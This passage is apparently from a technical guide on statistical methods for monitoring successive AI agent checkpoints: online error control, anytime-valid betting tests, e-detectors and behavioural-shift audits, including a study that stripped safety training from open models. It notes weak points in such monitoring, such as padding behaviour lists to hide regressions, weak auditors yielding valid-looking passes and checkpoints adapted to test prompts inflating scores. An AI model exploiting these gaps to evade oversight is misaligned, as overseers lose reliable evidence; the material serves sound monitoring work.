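Alpha-spending avoids this by dividing the allowed error rate α among the tests in advance. Evaluators choose positive numbers γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that add up to one and test at level αγₜ in week t. If they know they will test one behaviour for 50 weeks, they can use 0.05/50 = 0.001 every week. If the programme has no fixed end, the levels have to shrink. Robertson and Wason give, for example, the sequence 6α/(π²t²), which sets the level at 0.030 in the first week, 0.0012 in the fifth and 0.000012 in the fiftieth.

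Alpha-spending controls the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on one another, but *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) proposes more powerful methods. Its online fallback method passes the significance level of a rejected test on to later tests, which helps little unless the real changes come early. Its ADDIS-Spending method is much more powerful. It deducts from the error budget only for tests with middling p-values, because the smallest probably reflect real changes and the largest mostly come from behaviours that improved. However, it requires tests to be independent, or dependent only on others close in time.

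Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, allows the budget to grow. Evaluators start with some "wealth", pay for each test and earn more with each rejection. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, write the rule as

W(t) = W(t − 1) − φₜ + Rₜψₜ

where φₜ is the price of test t, ψₜ is the reward, and Rₜ is 1 if the test rejects and 0 otherwise. A rejection increases the denominator of the false discovery rate, so the numerator can afford to increase too.

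LORD (levels based on recent discovery) is a family of such rules. The version called LORD++ sets the level for week t at

αₜ = w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + α[ γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + … ]

where w₀ is the starting wealth and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the weeks of earlier alarms. The first term spreads the starting wealth over all future weeks. Each alarm then adds a new sum, which the rule spreads over the following weeks in the same proportions. The first alarm earns only α − w₀, because going from no rejections to one leaves max(R, 1) unchanged.

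Take α = 0.05 and w₀ = 0.025, as Robertson and Wason do, with their standard sequence, which begins 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082, 0.0070. Five weekly tests of file deletion might then go like this:

| Week | p-value | Alpha-spending level | LORD++ level | LORD++ result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.00268 | 0.00134 | no alarm |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00058 | 0.00029 | alarm |
| 3 | 0.0300 | 0.00050 | 0.00159 | no alarm |
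| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00041 | 0.00050 | alarm |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.00035 | 0.00310 | alarm |

In week 5 the LORD++ level is 0.025 × 0.0070 + 0.025 × 0.0099 + 0.05 × 0.0535 ≈ 0.0031, about nine times the alpha-spending level, and only LORD++ raises the third alarm.

LORD++ is most sensitive just after an alarm and becomes steadily less so until the next one. If the agent went 49 weeks without an alarm, the level in week 50 would be about 0.00002, and the rule would miss all but the largest changes just when the developer had come to trust the agent. Statisticians call this loss of sensitivity alpha-death. The opposite problem is piggybacking, where a run of true alarms raises the level so much that false alarms become more likely afterwards. Robertson and colleagues describe versions that reduce both problems by giving old results less and less weight.

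A simpler remedy for a programme of known length is LOND, a related rule that multiplies a fixed level by one plus the number of alarms so far. With 50 weeks, that is 0.001 × (1 + alarms), which never falls below the equal Bonferroni share. LOND would raise the same three alarms in the table. In Robertson and Wason's simulations of 50 correlated tests, this form of LOND detected more real effects than the other online methods when fewer than about 40% of the null hypotheses were false.

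The more elaborate rules are worthwhile only when there are many tests. Robertson and colleagues applied several methods to 172,328 tests of how disabling a gene affects mice. Uncorrected testing rejected 35,575 null hypotheses, Benjamini-Hochberg 12,907, LORD++ 8,517 and alpha-spending only 795. But in a prostate cancer trial of seven treatments, LORD++ identified none as effective, while a plain Bonferroni correction identified one. Robertson and colleagues suggest that online methods become worthwhile at about 1,000 tests, which is the size of the agent's whole programme. Since the programme's tests arrive 20 at a time, a batched method that runs Benjamini-Hochberg within each week and carries the budget over to the next would suit it better than applying LORD++ to one test at a time.

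### What correction costs

Suppose the deletion rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, and evaluators compare two unpaired samples of 2,000 trials each. The rise is about 2.9 standard errors, so the power of a one-sided test is roughly 1 − Φ(z − 2.9), where z is the cut-off for the chosen significance level.

| Correction | Level per test | Power | Expected false alarms in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 90% | 50 |
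| Bonferroni over one week | 0.0025 | 54% | 2.5 |
| Bonferroni over the year | 0.00005 | 16% | 0.05 |

The yearly correction would miss five out of six such worsenings. Pairing doesn't solve this problem, because the paired test's power to detect the earlier rise of 0.75 points falls from 91% to 58% with the weekly correction and to 19% with the yearly one. Under the yearly correction, the exact sign test also needs at least 15 prompts whose results differ, all for the worse, before it can raise an alarm.

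Running more trials can restore the lost power. With the yearly correction, the unpaired test needs about 6,300 trials per checkpoint to get back to 90% power. That is only about three times as many as it needs without the correction, even though the threshold is 1,000 times stricter.

Strict correction also makes the remaining alarms overstate small rises. An observed rise has to be at least 2 points to cross the yearly threshold, so if the true rise is 1.5 points, every alarm will overstate it. The same thing happens in medicine. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,551 randomised trials. Among results with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

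Evaluators can divide the budget unequally. If file deletion gets half of the week's 5%, the power for that behaviour rises from 54% to 83%, and the power for each of the other 19 behaviours drops to 46%. The developer should set these shares before the results come in.

### When every behaviour must pass

All these corrections make it harder to raise an alarm, which is dangerous if an update ships whenever no alarm is raised. A developer could make a serious regression harder to detect by adding trivial behaviours to the list. Going from 20 tests a week to 200 would cut the weekly Bonferroni level to 0.00025 and reduce the power in the example above from 54% to 28%.

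Non-inferiority tests remove this problem because their null hypothesis is that the update is unacceptable. Suppose an update ships only if it passes one of these tests, at the 5% level, for each of the 20 behaviours. An update that is unacceptable on any behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that behaviour, and having to pass the other 19 cannot raise its chance of shipping. The tests therefore need no correction across behaviours, and dividing 5% by 20 would needlessly block good updates. Feng and colleagues use the same logic in their approval policies.

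The errors still add up across updates. If all 50 updates were barely unacceptable, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of clearing at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Testing every behaviour at 0.001 would bring this down to 5%.

The harder problem is getting good updates through. With a tolerance of half a point and 2,000 trials, an unchanged agent passes one test 64% of the time. If all 20 behaviours have this pass rate and are independent, the agent passes the full set about once in 7,500 attempts, so the developer would almost never ship an update. For a 90% chance of passing all 20, the developer needs about 8,800 trials per behaviour, or 2,200 if the tolerance is a full point. At the 0.001 significance level, those numbers rise to about 16,000 and 4,000.

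The 92% figure is a worst case, because few updates will fall exactly on the boundary. If an update makes one behaviour a full point worse when the tolerance is half a point, it has only about a 0.01% chance of passing at the 5% level. The stricter level therefore protects mainly against updates that are slightly too bad. A regular comparison with the original checkpoint detects those once they accumulate, and needs far less testing than checking every behaviour at the 0.001 level. For most behaviours, it is better to test each update at the 5% level and make that regular comparison. The stricter level makes sense for behaviours where slightly exceeding the tolerance would do serious harm immediately.

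The false discovery rate is a poor criterion for clearing updates. An update ships when the test rejects the hypothesis that it is bad, so a 5% rate would allow an average of one bad update in every 20 shipped. Under LORD++, a series of harmless updates would also increase the developer's error budget, making it easier to clear a doubtful one. The benchmark rule in Feng and colleagues' fourth policy prevents this by increasing the budget only for proven improvements.

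### When the tests are correlated

Evaluators might save money by testing the original checkpoint once and comparing all 50 successors with that score. If the original happened to fail on unusually few prompts, every successor would look worse than it is. With samples of equal size and no real change, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of about 0.5. Drug trials in which several treatments share one control group have the same structure.

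For one behaviour tested at 5%, this correlation lowers the chance of any false alarm in 50 weeks from 92% to about 47%. The expected number stays at 2.5, so the false alarms are clustered. Programmes with at least one false alarm will have about five on average, compared with between two and three if the tests were independent. An average such as the false discovery rate does not show this clustering. For such cases, *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) recommends limiting the probability that the share of false rejections exceeds a set value.

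By contrast, reusing last week's score gives neighbouring comparisons a correlation of about −0.5. A bad draw in week 10 makes that week's checkpoint look worse than week 9's and makes week 11's look like an improvement. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) proves that LORD controls the false discovery rate when tests close together in time are positively related, so the proof doesn't cover these negatively correlated comparisons.

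Bonferroni, Holm and alpha-spending work under any dependence. So does a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that divides its limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6. In the week with seven small p-values, that version would flag only one behaviour, fewer than Bonferroni. The ordinary version is probably safe enough. In Robertson and Wason's simulations, with correlations of plus or minus 0.5, Benjamini-Hochberg, LORD and LOND stayed within 5%. SAFFRON, a more aggressive relative of LORD, reached about 8% with 1,000 tests. *e-GAI* (2025) handles dependent tests using e-values, an alternative to p-values, but its budget can't grow after a rejection.

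The simplest remedy is to run both checkpoints again on fresh prompts for each comparison. This doubles the number of trials but removes the shared error and makes pairing possible. It doesn't remove the separate dependence that arises when developers train the next checkpoint in response to earlier results.

### The best of several checkpoints

Developers often pick the checkpoint with the best score, for release or as a version to fall back on. That score will usually be too good, because checkpoints come out on top partly through luck. If N checkpoints have the same true score μ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, then

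E[ best score ] ≤ μ + σ √( 2 ln N )

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used this expression to estimate how much a company could gain by privately entering many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. With 50 identical versions and a standard deviation of 6.34 points, it gives a gain of 17.7 points from luck alone. That is an upper bound, and the average gain is about 2.25σ, or 14.3 points.

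For file deletion, the best score is the lowest. If all 50 checkpoints delete files 2% of the time, and each score has a standard error of 0.31 points, the best score will be about 1.3%. The usual 95% interval around it runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. Patra and Jha warn of this problem when a study reports only the most impressive of 20 outcomes. If the 20 true effects are equal and the errors are independent and normal, a 95% interval around the best result contains the truth only about 60% of the time.

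Correlated errors reduce the inflation, because luck that all the checkpoints share doesn't create differences between their scores. If every pair has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At 0.74, the correlation in the paired example, it would be about half as large. Here ρ is the correlation between overall scores, which can be much lower than the correlation between answers to individual questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that in one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 between answers to individual questions but only 0.46 between overall scores when the questions were resampled. Using 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the inflation by more than half.

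Many rankings are too close to call even without selection. Yang and Chen found no statistical support for 391 of the 394 claimed differences they checked between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, and every reversal involved the same three closely matched models. Even with family-wise error control, their method separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, leaving only the near-ties unresolved.

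A developer who has picked the best of 50 checkpoints should test it again on fresh prompts and report only the second result. The ordinary confidence interval is valid for that result because it comes from one new test of one checkpoint.

### Strict thresholds or cheap alarms

Retesting can also replace most of the correction for alarms. Evaluators could run all 1,000 tests at an uncorrected 5% level, then retest only the behaviours that raise an alarm, using new prompts and a much stricter level. If nothing has changed, the first round produces about 50 false alarms a year. Retesting at the 0.001 level would confirm an average of 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 false alarms a year, the same as a Bonferroni correction over all 1,000 tests.

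The screen has 90% power to detect the rise from 2% to 3.5%. A retest with 6,000 trials on each of the two checkpoints has 97% power, so the two stages together catch about 87% of such rises. The 50 retests add 600,000 trials to the original two million. A single stage with the yearly Bonferroni correction would need about six million trials for the same power. Screening at the 10% significance level would raise the first stage's power to 95% and double the number of retests.

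The retest has to use new prompts because the old ones would reproduce much of the luck that caused the alarm. The previous checkpoint should stay in use until the retest finishes. With 20 behaviours, this wait would delay about 64% of harmless updates, so a developer who ships every few hours would need the retests to run automatically.

Confirming alarms on new data matters most when evaluators do not know in advance what to look for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposed differences between a model's behaviour before and after a change. A second model then tried to tell the two versions' answers apart on prompts that the first had not seen. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, about 108 of 135 proposed differences held up for a model retrained on another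 model's reasoning, but only about 41 of 135 held up for a model that had received a narrow edit to its knowledge.

Without a test that controls the false discovery rate, most reported patterns of behaviour can be false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models search other models for patterns of behaviour, then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the search method. Using half of the queries for a formal test reduced this share to around the 10% target, but the searches then found 36% fewer true patterns on average. This loss is serious if the missing patterns include dangerous ones. A safety team could act only on the confirmed patterns, while keeping the unconfirmed ones on a watch list and retesting them at the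 next checkpoint.

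## Checking results continuously without raising the error rate

The answer often looks clear well before the end of a retest with 6,000 trials on each checkpoint, and stopping early would save a lot of compute. But an ordinary p-value assumes that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance and tested once, at the end. Checking the p-value as results come in and stopping when it drops below 0.05, which statisticians call optional stopping, raises the false alarm rate far above 5%.

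### Stopping at the first significant result

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the classical figures. Two treatments are identical, and researchers run a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points as patients accumulate. The chance that at least one of those tests comes out significant is:

| Looks at the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
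| **Chance of a false alarm** | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

An evaluator who runs 2,000 prompts in ten batches of 200 and checks after each batch has about a 19% false alarm rate. Patra and Jha got a false alarm rate of 37.6% in a simulation with 100 checks, almost exactly the classical figure.

The false positive rate climbs more slowly than it would over independent tests (ten of those would give 40%) because each look includes all the earlier data, but it never levels off. As trials accumulate, the estimate gets closer to the truth and its standard error shrinks too, so the ratio of the error to the standard error keeps fluctuating and will eventually pass 1.96 by chance.

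A developer who wants to ship has the opposite temptation, to keep extending a non-inferiority test until the new checkpoint passes. This raises the rate of false clearances in the same way, and a developer can easily do it innocently because collecting more data after an inconclusive result seems careful.

If the evaluator can plan when to check the results, a stricter significance threshold is enough. With ten equally spaced checks, testing at about the 1% level each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee without a plan, however often the evaluator checks and whenever testing stops.

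### Testing by betting

Suppose one of the agent's 20 behaviours is emailing the wrong person, and the developer accepts a rate of up to 1%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 1%, and the evaluator worries that it might have risen to 5%. Each trial multiplies the evidence by the probability of its result at 5%, divided by the probability at 1%:

- **Failure:** 0.05 / 0.01 = 5
- **Pass:** 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

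The evidence starts at 1, and the alarm sounds if it reaches 20. If the agent fails on trials 10, 20 and 21, the evidence goes like this:

| Trials | Results | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | nine passes | 0.69 |
| 10 | failure | 3.4 |
| 11–19 | nine passes | 2.4 |
| 20 | failure | 11.9 |
| 21 | failure | 59.5 |

The alarm sounds at trial 21, and the evaluator can stop there.

One can read the evidence as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, no rule for when to stop lets the gambler expect to leave with more than 1. That limits the chance of ever reaching 20. If it were greater than 1 in 20, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and expect to leave with more than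 1. This is Ville's inequality:

P( evidence ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

The word "ever" makes optional stopping harmless, because the 5% already covers every possible look.

The amount of money at any stopping point is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. The running record of these amounts is an e-process. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid but usually conservative p-value.

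If the true rate is 5%, the betting test takes about 90 trials on average to raise an alarm. An ordinary test with a fixed number of trials needs 132 for 90% power. The betting test therefore needs fewer trials on average when something is badly wrong, although an unlucky run can take much longer.

The choice of bet affects which error rates the test is likely to detect. A gambler who bets on 5% makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. At 2%, twice the limit, the evidence would shrink and the alarm would probably never sound. The evaluator can split the starting stake between several bets, such as 2%, 5% and 10%, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. With three equal bets, if only one succeeds, it has to reach 60 instead of 20 to trigger the alarm.

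To clear a checkpoint, the evaluator bets on passes instead of failures. If the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at least 5%, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.04 and each failure divides it by 5. Clearance then takes 73 passes in a row, compared with 59 for an ordinary test of fixed size. In exchange for the 14 extra trials, the evaluator can continue testing after a failure without invalidating the result.

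The same method also gives interval estimates. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible behaviour rate, and at each point keeps the rates whose bets have never reached 20. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true rate. For the checkpoint that deleted files on 40 of 2,000 prompts, the ordinary interval ran from 1.4% to 2.6%. A confidence sequence that spreads its stakes evenly over all rates gives about 1.0% to 3.5% at the same point, about twice as wide. A better choice of stakes would narrow it somewhat.

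### When the model changes during the test

The gambler's argument still holds when the model changes between trials. If the prompts are fresh and every checkpoint so far has a rate of at most 1%, each new trial is still a fair or losing bet. An evaluator can therefore accumulate evidence across checkpoints to test the claim that every checkpoint so far is acceptable.

The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the test becomes slow. After 200 trials without a failure, the evidence has fallen to 0.00026. If the next checkpoint is bad, raising the evidence to 20 takes seven failures in a row, compared with two at the start. At a true failure rate of 5%, the alarm would take about 290 trials instead of 90. After a week of 2,000 trials without a failure, it would take more than 2,000 further trials, so the new checkpoint would be in use for over a week before the alarm. An alarm also shows only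 that some checkpoint was unacceptable, which may not be the current one.

The remedy is to restart. One old rule, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), never lets the evidence fall below its starting value before the next bet. Another, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, places a new stake of 1 at every trial and adds up what all the stakes are worth. If Lₙ is the multiplier from trial n (5 or 0.96), the running totals are

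CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ × max( Mₙ₋₁, 1 )

Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ × ( Mₙ₋₁ + 1 )

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends these rules to any problem that has an e-process. An e-detector is a nonnegative total whose expected value, whenever one stops, is at most the expected number of trials so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts total meets this condition because each trial adds one new stake and no stake grows on average.

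Restarting changes the guarantee. The gambler now puts in new money all the time, so on an acceptable model the total may eventually cross any threshold. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches b, at trial N, then

b ≤ E[ M at trial N ] ≤ E[ N ]

so the average time to a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length, is at least b trials. A threshold of 20 would be useless here. With no failures at all, the Shiryaev–Roberts total passes 20 after 45 trials, simply because new stakes come in faster than the old ones shrink. To go 50 weeks on average between false alarms, at 2,000 trials a week, the threshold has to be 100,000. This costs less than one might expect, since the evidence grows exponentially once the model is bad. CUSUM with that threshold would detect a jump to 5% in about 270 trials.

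A monitor can meet a required average time to false alarm and still usually raise false alarms early. For example, it could raise one at once nine times out of ten and otherwise wait ten times as long as required. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within the first t trials is at most t/b, where b is the threshold. With a threshold of 100,000, that chance is at most 2% in the first week. Over the full 50 weeks the bound reaches 100%, so it gives no guarantee for the whole period.

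The evaluator can do better with the agent that has weekly checkpoints, because its weights are frozen during each test. A change can only begin when a new checkpoint arrives, so the evaluator needs 50 new stakes rather than 100,000. Ramdas lets the "clock" that limits the total count something other than trials. If it counts checkpoints, a threshold of 50 gives an average of at least 50 checkpoints between false alarms, and the evaluator detects a jump to 5% in about 110 trials. A threshold of 1,000 limits the chance of any false alarm in the 50 weeks to 50/1,000, or 5%, and detection takes about 180 trials.

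Shin and colleagues show that, in a programme with no fixed end, the stakes can shrink over time so that their total never exceeds 1. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but later changes take longer to detect because the stakes placed on them start smaller.

All of this assumes a stated limit, such as 1%. Often the evaluator has no exact description of how the original agent behaves and only wants to know whether the outputs still look like the original's. For this case, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a calibration set, a sample of outputs from before any change. At each step the bettor guesses how the outputs may have shifted, scores how well the next output fits that guess, and wins if the score is higher than the calibration set's average. The bettor can be a language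 model that proposes concepts to look for. The bets are fair only if the bettor never sees the calibration set. The guarantee against false alarms is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, but 30 examples were enough to control them in the paper's experiments.

### Detecting any shift in behaviour

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) used betting to compare a language model with an altered version of itself. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring tool rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ and bets on the next batch. If the two sets have the same distribution, there is no difference to learn and the bets have no expected gain.

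They removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, saving ten checkpoints of each, and compared every checkpoint with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered Llama checkpoints. More heavily altered checkpoints took fewer prompts to detect. When they compared each original with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% with up to 4,000 prompts.

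Real updates always change something, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance, which divides the winnings at each step. The tolerance is a distance between two distributions of scores, as measured by the class of networks that place the bets. A developer therefore can't enter "half a percentage point" and has to calibrate it against a change already known to be harmless. Richter and colleagues used the distance produced by changing the model's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as tagging parts of speech. One of these versions had become more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

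The test checks for any difference, so it also flags improvements. In a translation experiment, it flagged a much better translator after 100 prompts in nearly every run. It suits screening for behaviours that need a full evaluation, as Richter and colleagues suggest. They warn that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that ordinary prompts would seldom contain.

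### Deciding whether to accept an update

Agents that rewrite their own prompts or skills usually keep a change if it raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and replaces it with a paired betting test. The old and new versions answer the same questions. A question that only the new version gets right multiplies the evidence by 1.5, one that only the old version gets right halves it, and ties don't count. The agent accepts the change if the evidence reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

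The bet can also test for worsening. In the file-deletion example, 20 prompts changed for the worse and 5 for the better, which gives evidence of 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 104, well above the threshold of 20. The corresponding p-value is 1/104, or about 0.01. The sign test gives a smaller p-value, 0.002, because it doesn't allow for stopping at any time.

ZayxShawn tried both rules on small Qwen2.5 models that improved their own prompts for school mathematics problems. Forty test questions were used to decide which changes to accept, and 120 separate ones to judge whether each accepted change had really helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. In the other, no large improvement was available, and random sampling made the scores noisy.

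| Experiment | Model | Greedy: changes accepted per run | Greedy: share false | PACE: changes accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| One real improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

When there was one real improvement, PACE accepted it every time, accepted nothing else, and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 5 points when there was no real improvement to find.

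An ordinary paired test of fixed size did about as well as PACE in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring evidence at all. PACE's betting test was more robust when ZayxShawn varied the significance level and the number of questions, but it missed some smaller gains. With a milder harmful instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. This is partly because the bet is fixed, so the evidence grows on average only if the new version wins more than about 63% of the questions on which the two versions differ.

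PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each proposed change. Over 50 weekly updates with no real improvement, a developer could still expect up to 2.5 false acceptances. The agent also proposes changes after seeing results on the same 40 questions, a case the theorem doesn't cover. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and relies on the experiments there.

### Choosing the next case while testing

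Human auditors rarely work through a fixed list. They try something, see a failure, and look for more like it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show what such an audit can prove. They set up two null hypotheses:

- **The model's null:** every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases meets a minimum accuracy.
- **The auditor's null:** the auditor's way of searching will settle on a subgroup that falls short.

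At each step the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the model will get it wrong. If the model's null is true, this is a losing bet whichever subgroup the auditor picks, so the auditor is free to use earlier failures to choose the next one. Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a weakness, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so both tests can be run at the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing.

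The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions with simulated answers, in which the model was weak at chemistry. An auditor who already knew this needed only 15 to 25 graded answers to prove it. Auditors who had to find the weakness needed more answers. They did best when they adjusted their bets as they learned and spread them over different starting points, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, because their early guesses were poor and would otherwise have lowered the total.

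The second experiment audited a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor, which was given only the text, learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

Passing the audit means much less than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the chemistry weakness and certified the model. These certificates were statistically valid because the null hypothesis concerned the auditor's own search, so a developer could obtain one by hiring a weak auditor. An auditor also can't pass a model quickly, because no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis has useful power until the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance.

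### When the bets are not fair

In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran a betting monitor on a system that kept learning while in use. The system corrected the forecasts of three frozen models on five real datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor bet that the latest forecasting errors would look unusual compared with the previous 250. Its guarantee assumes the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

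Han and Qu ran 135 tests on unaltered data. If the assumption had held, the monitor should have raised an alarm in at most about 7. It raised one in all 135, often hundreds of times in a run. Real data may contain real changes, so this alone doesn't show that the alarms were false. But the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on random scores, and in 60 of 60 when they ran the whole learning system on artificial data with no drift. The system's own learning made its errors depend on one another. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

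The system's response to the alarms did more harm than the alarms did. Each alarm made the system partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty and learn faster. During one difficult stretch of the weather data, alarms came every 5 to 10 steps, and the forecasts of two of the three models went out of control in every run. An agent that automatically rolled back or retrained after each alarm could have similar problems, which is another reason to retest before acting.

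A weekly test of a frozen agent is much safer than this, since the evaluator controls which prompts come next. Live traffic is closer to Han and Qu's case, because one user's tasks tend to resemble each other. Even a controlled test can go wrong if it runs related prompts one after another. Suppose each scenario has five variants, and the agent emails the wrong person on all five variants of one scenario in 100. Its overall error rate is 1%, which is acceptable, but five failures in a row multiply the evidence against it by 3,125, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 25 scenarios is about 22%. Betting once per scenario, rather than once per variant, avoids this problem.

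Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor on data that contains no change. For the agent, that means running the original checkpoint through the whole procedure many times, as if it were a series of new checkpoints, and counting the false alarms.

### Error budgets with e-values

Anytime-validity covers one stream of evidence, and the agent has 20 behaviours and 50 weeks. E-values fit into the methods for many tests with little change. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With K hypotheses, their version, e-BH, finds the largest k for which

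k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (αk)

and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. For 20 behaviours at a 5% false discovery rate, one alarm needs an e-value of 400, two need at least 200 each, and three at least 133 each. If the week's largest e-values were 900, 260, 150 and 60, the evaluator would flag three behaviours.

The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. With p-values, dependence can inflate the rate of the ordinary procedure by a factor of roughly log K, as *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes. But e-BH has low power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, so it misses real effects. For example, the file-deletion result's p-value of 0.002 passed even the weekly Bonferroni limit, but its e-value of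 104 is well short of the 400 it would need on its own.

An evaluator can combine an e-value of 104 with later results, unlike a p-value that just missed its limit. They can run the same two checkpoints on another 2,000 fresh prompts and multiply the new e-value by the old one. If the new e-value is also about 104, the product is about 10,800. Wang and Ramdas point out that multiplying is valid as long as the second e-value has an expected value of at most one given the first, and that averaging is always valid.

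For decisions that arrive week by week, Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, adapt LOND, which relaxes its threshold after each alarm. Their version, e-LOND, raises an alarm in week t when

e-value ≥ 1 / ( αγₜ × (1 + alarms so far) )

With an equal share for each of 50 weeks, the first alarm on a behaviour needs an e-value of 1,000, the second 500 and the third 333. A p-value version that allows for any dependence needs the same kind of correction as Benjamini-Hochberg, which makes its levels 4.5 times stricter by week 50. The e-value version, e-LOND, doesn't need that correction. The evaluator can also stop each week's test as soon as the evidence is conclusive, because a stopped e-process is still an e-value.

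Strict thresholds still allow large changes to be detected quickly. Covering all 20 behaviours for 50 weeks with a 5% chance of any false alarm takes a threshold of 20,000, and the evaluator would still detect a jump from 1% to 5% in about 250 trials. Small changes are much harder to confirm. With PACE's bet, raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 increases the minimum run of straight wins needed for acceptance from 8 to 18, which is hard to reach with 40 questions. ZayxShawn tried a false-discovery correction across rounds and found that at a strict setting it missed the one real improvement.

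Xu and Ramdas list reused data among the kinds of dependence that e-LOND can handle. This covers 50 checkpoints tested on the same prompts, but not a checkpoint whose developers adjusted its training after seeing the results on those prompts. Each e-value must have an expected value of at most one when its own null hypothesis is true, and a bad checkpoint that has adapted to the test prompts can violate this condition by producing strong evidence that it is good.

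## How reusing an evaluation set makes its scores too favourable

Using test results to decide what to do next can adapt a checkpoint to the test prompts, even if nobody trains on them.

Suppose the agent fails on 40 of the 2,000 file-deletion prompts, and its failure rate on such prompts in general is also 2%. Each proposed update fixes about 30% of the prompts that currently fail and breaks enough others to leave the general rate unchanged. The developer keeps an update if it lowers the number of failures on the 2,000 prompts, and otherwise returns to the previous checkpoint. The updates that are kept lowered that number only by luck. In this simple model, it falls to about 30 after ten weekly proposals and about 20 after 50, even though users still lose as many files as before.

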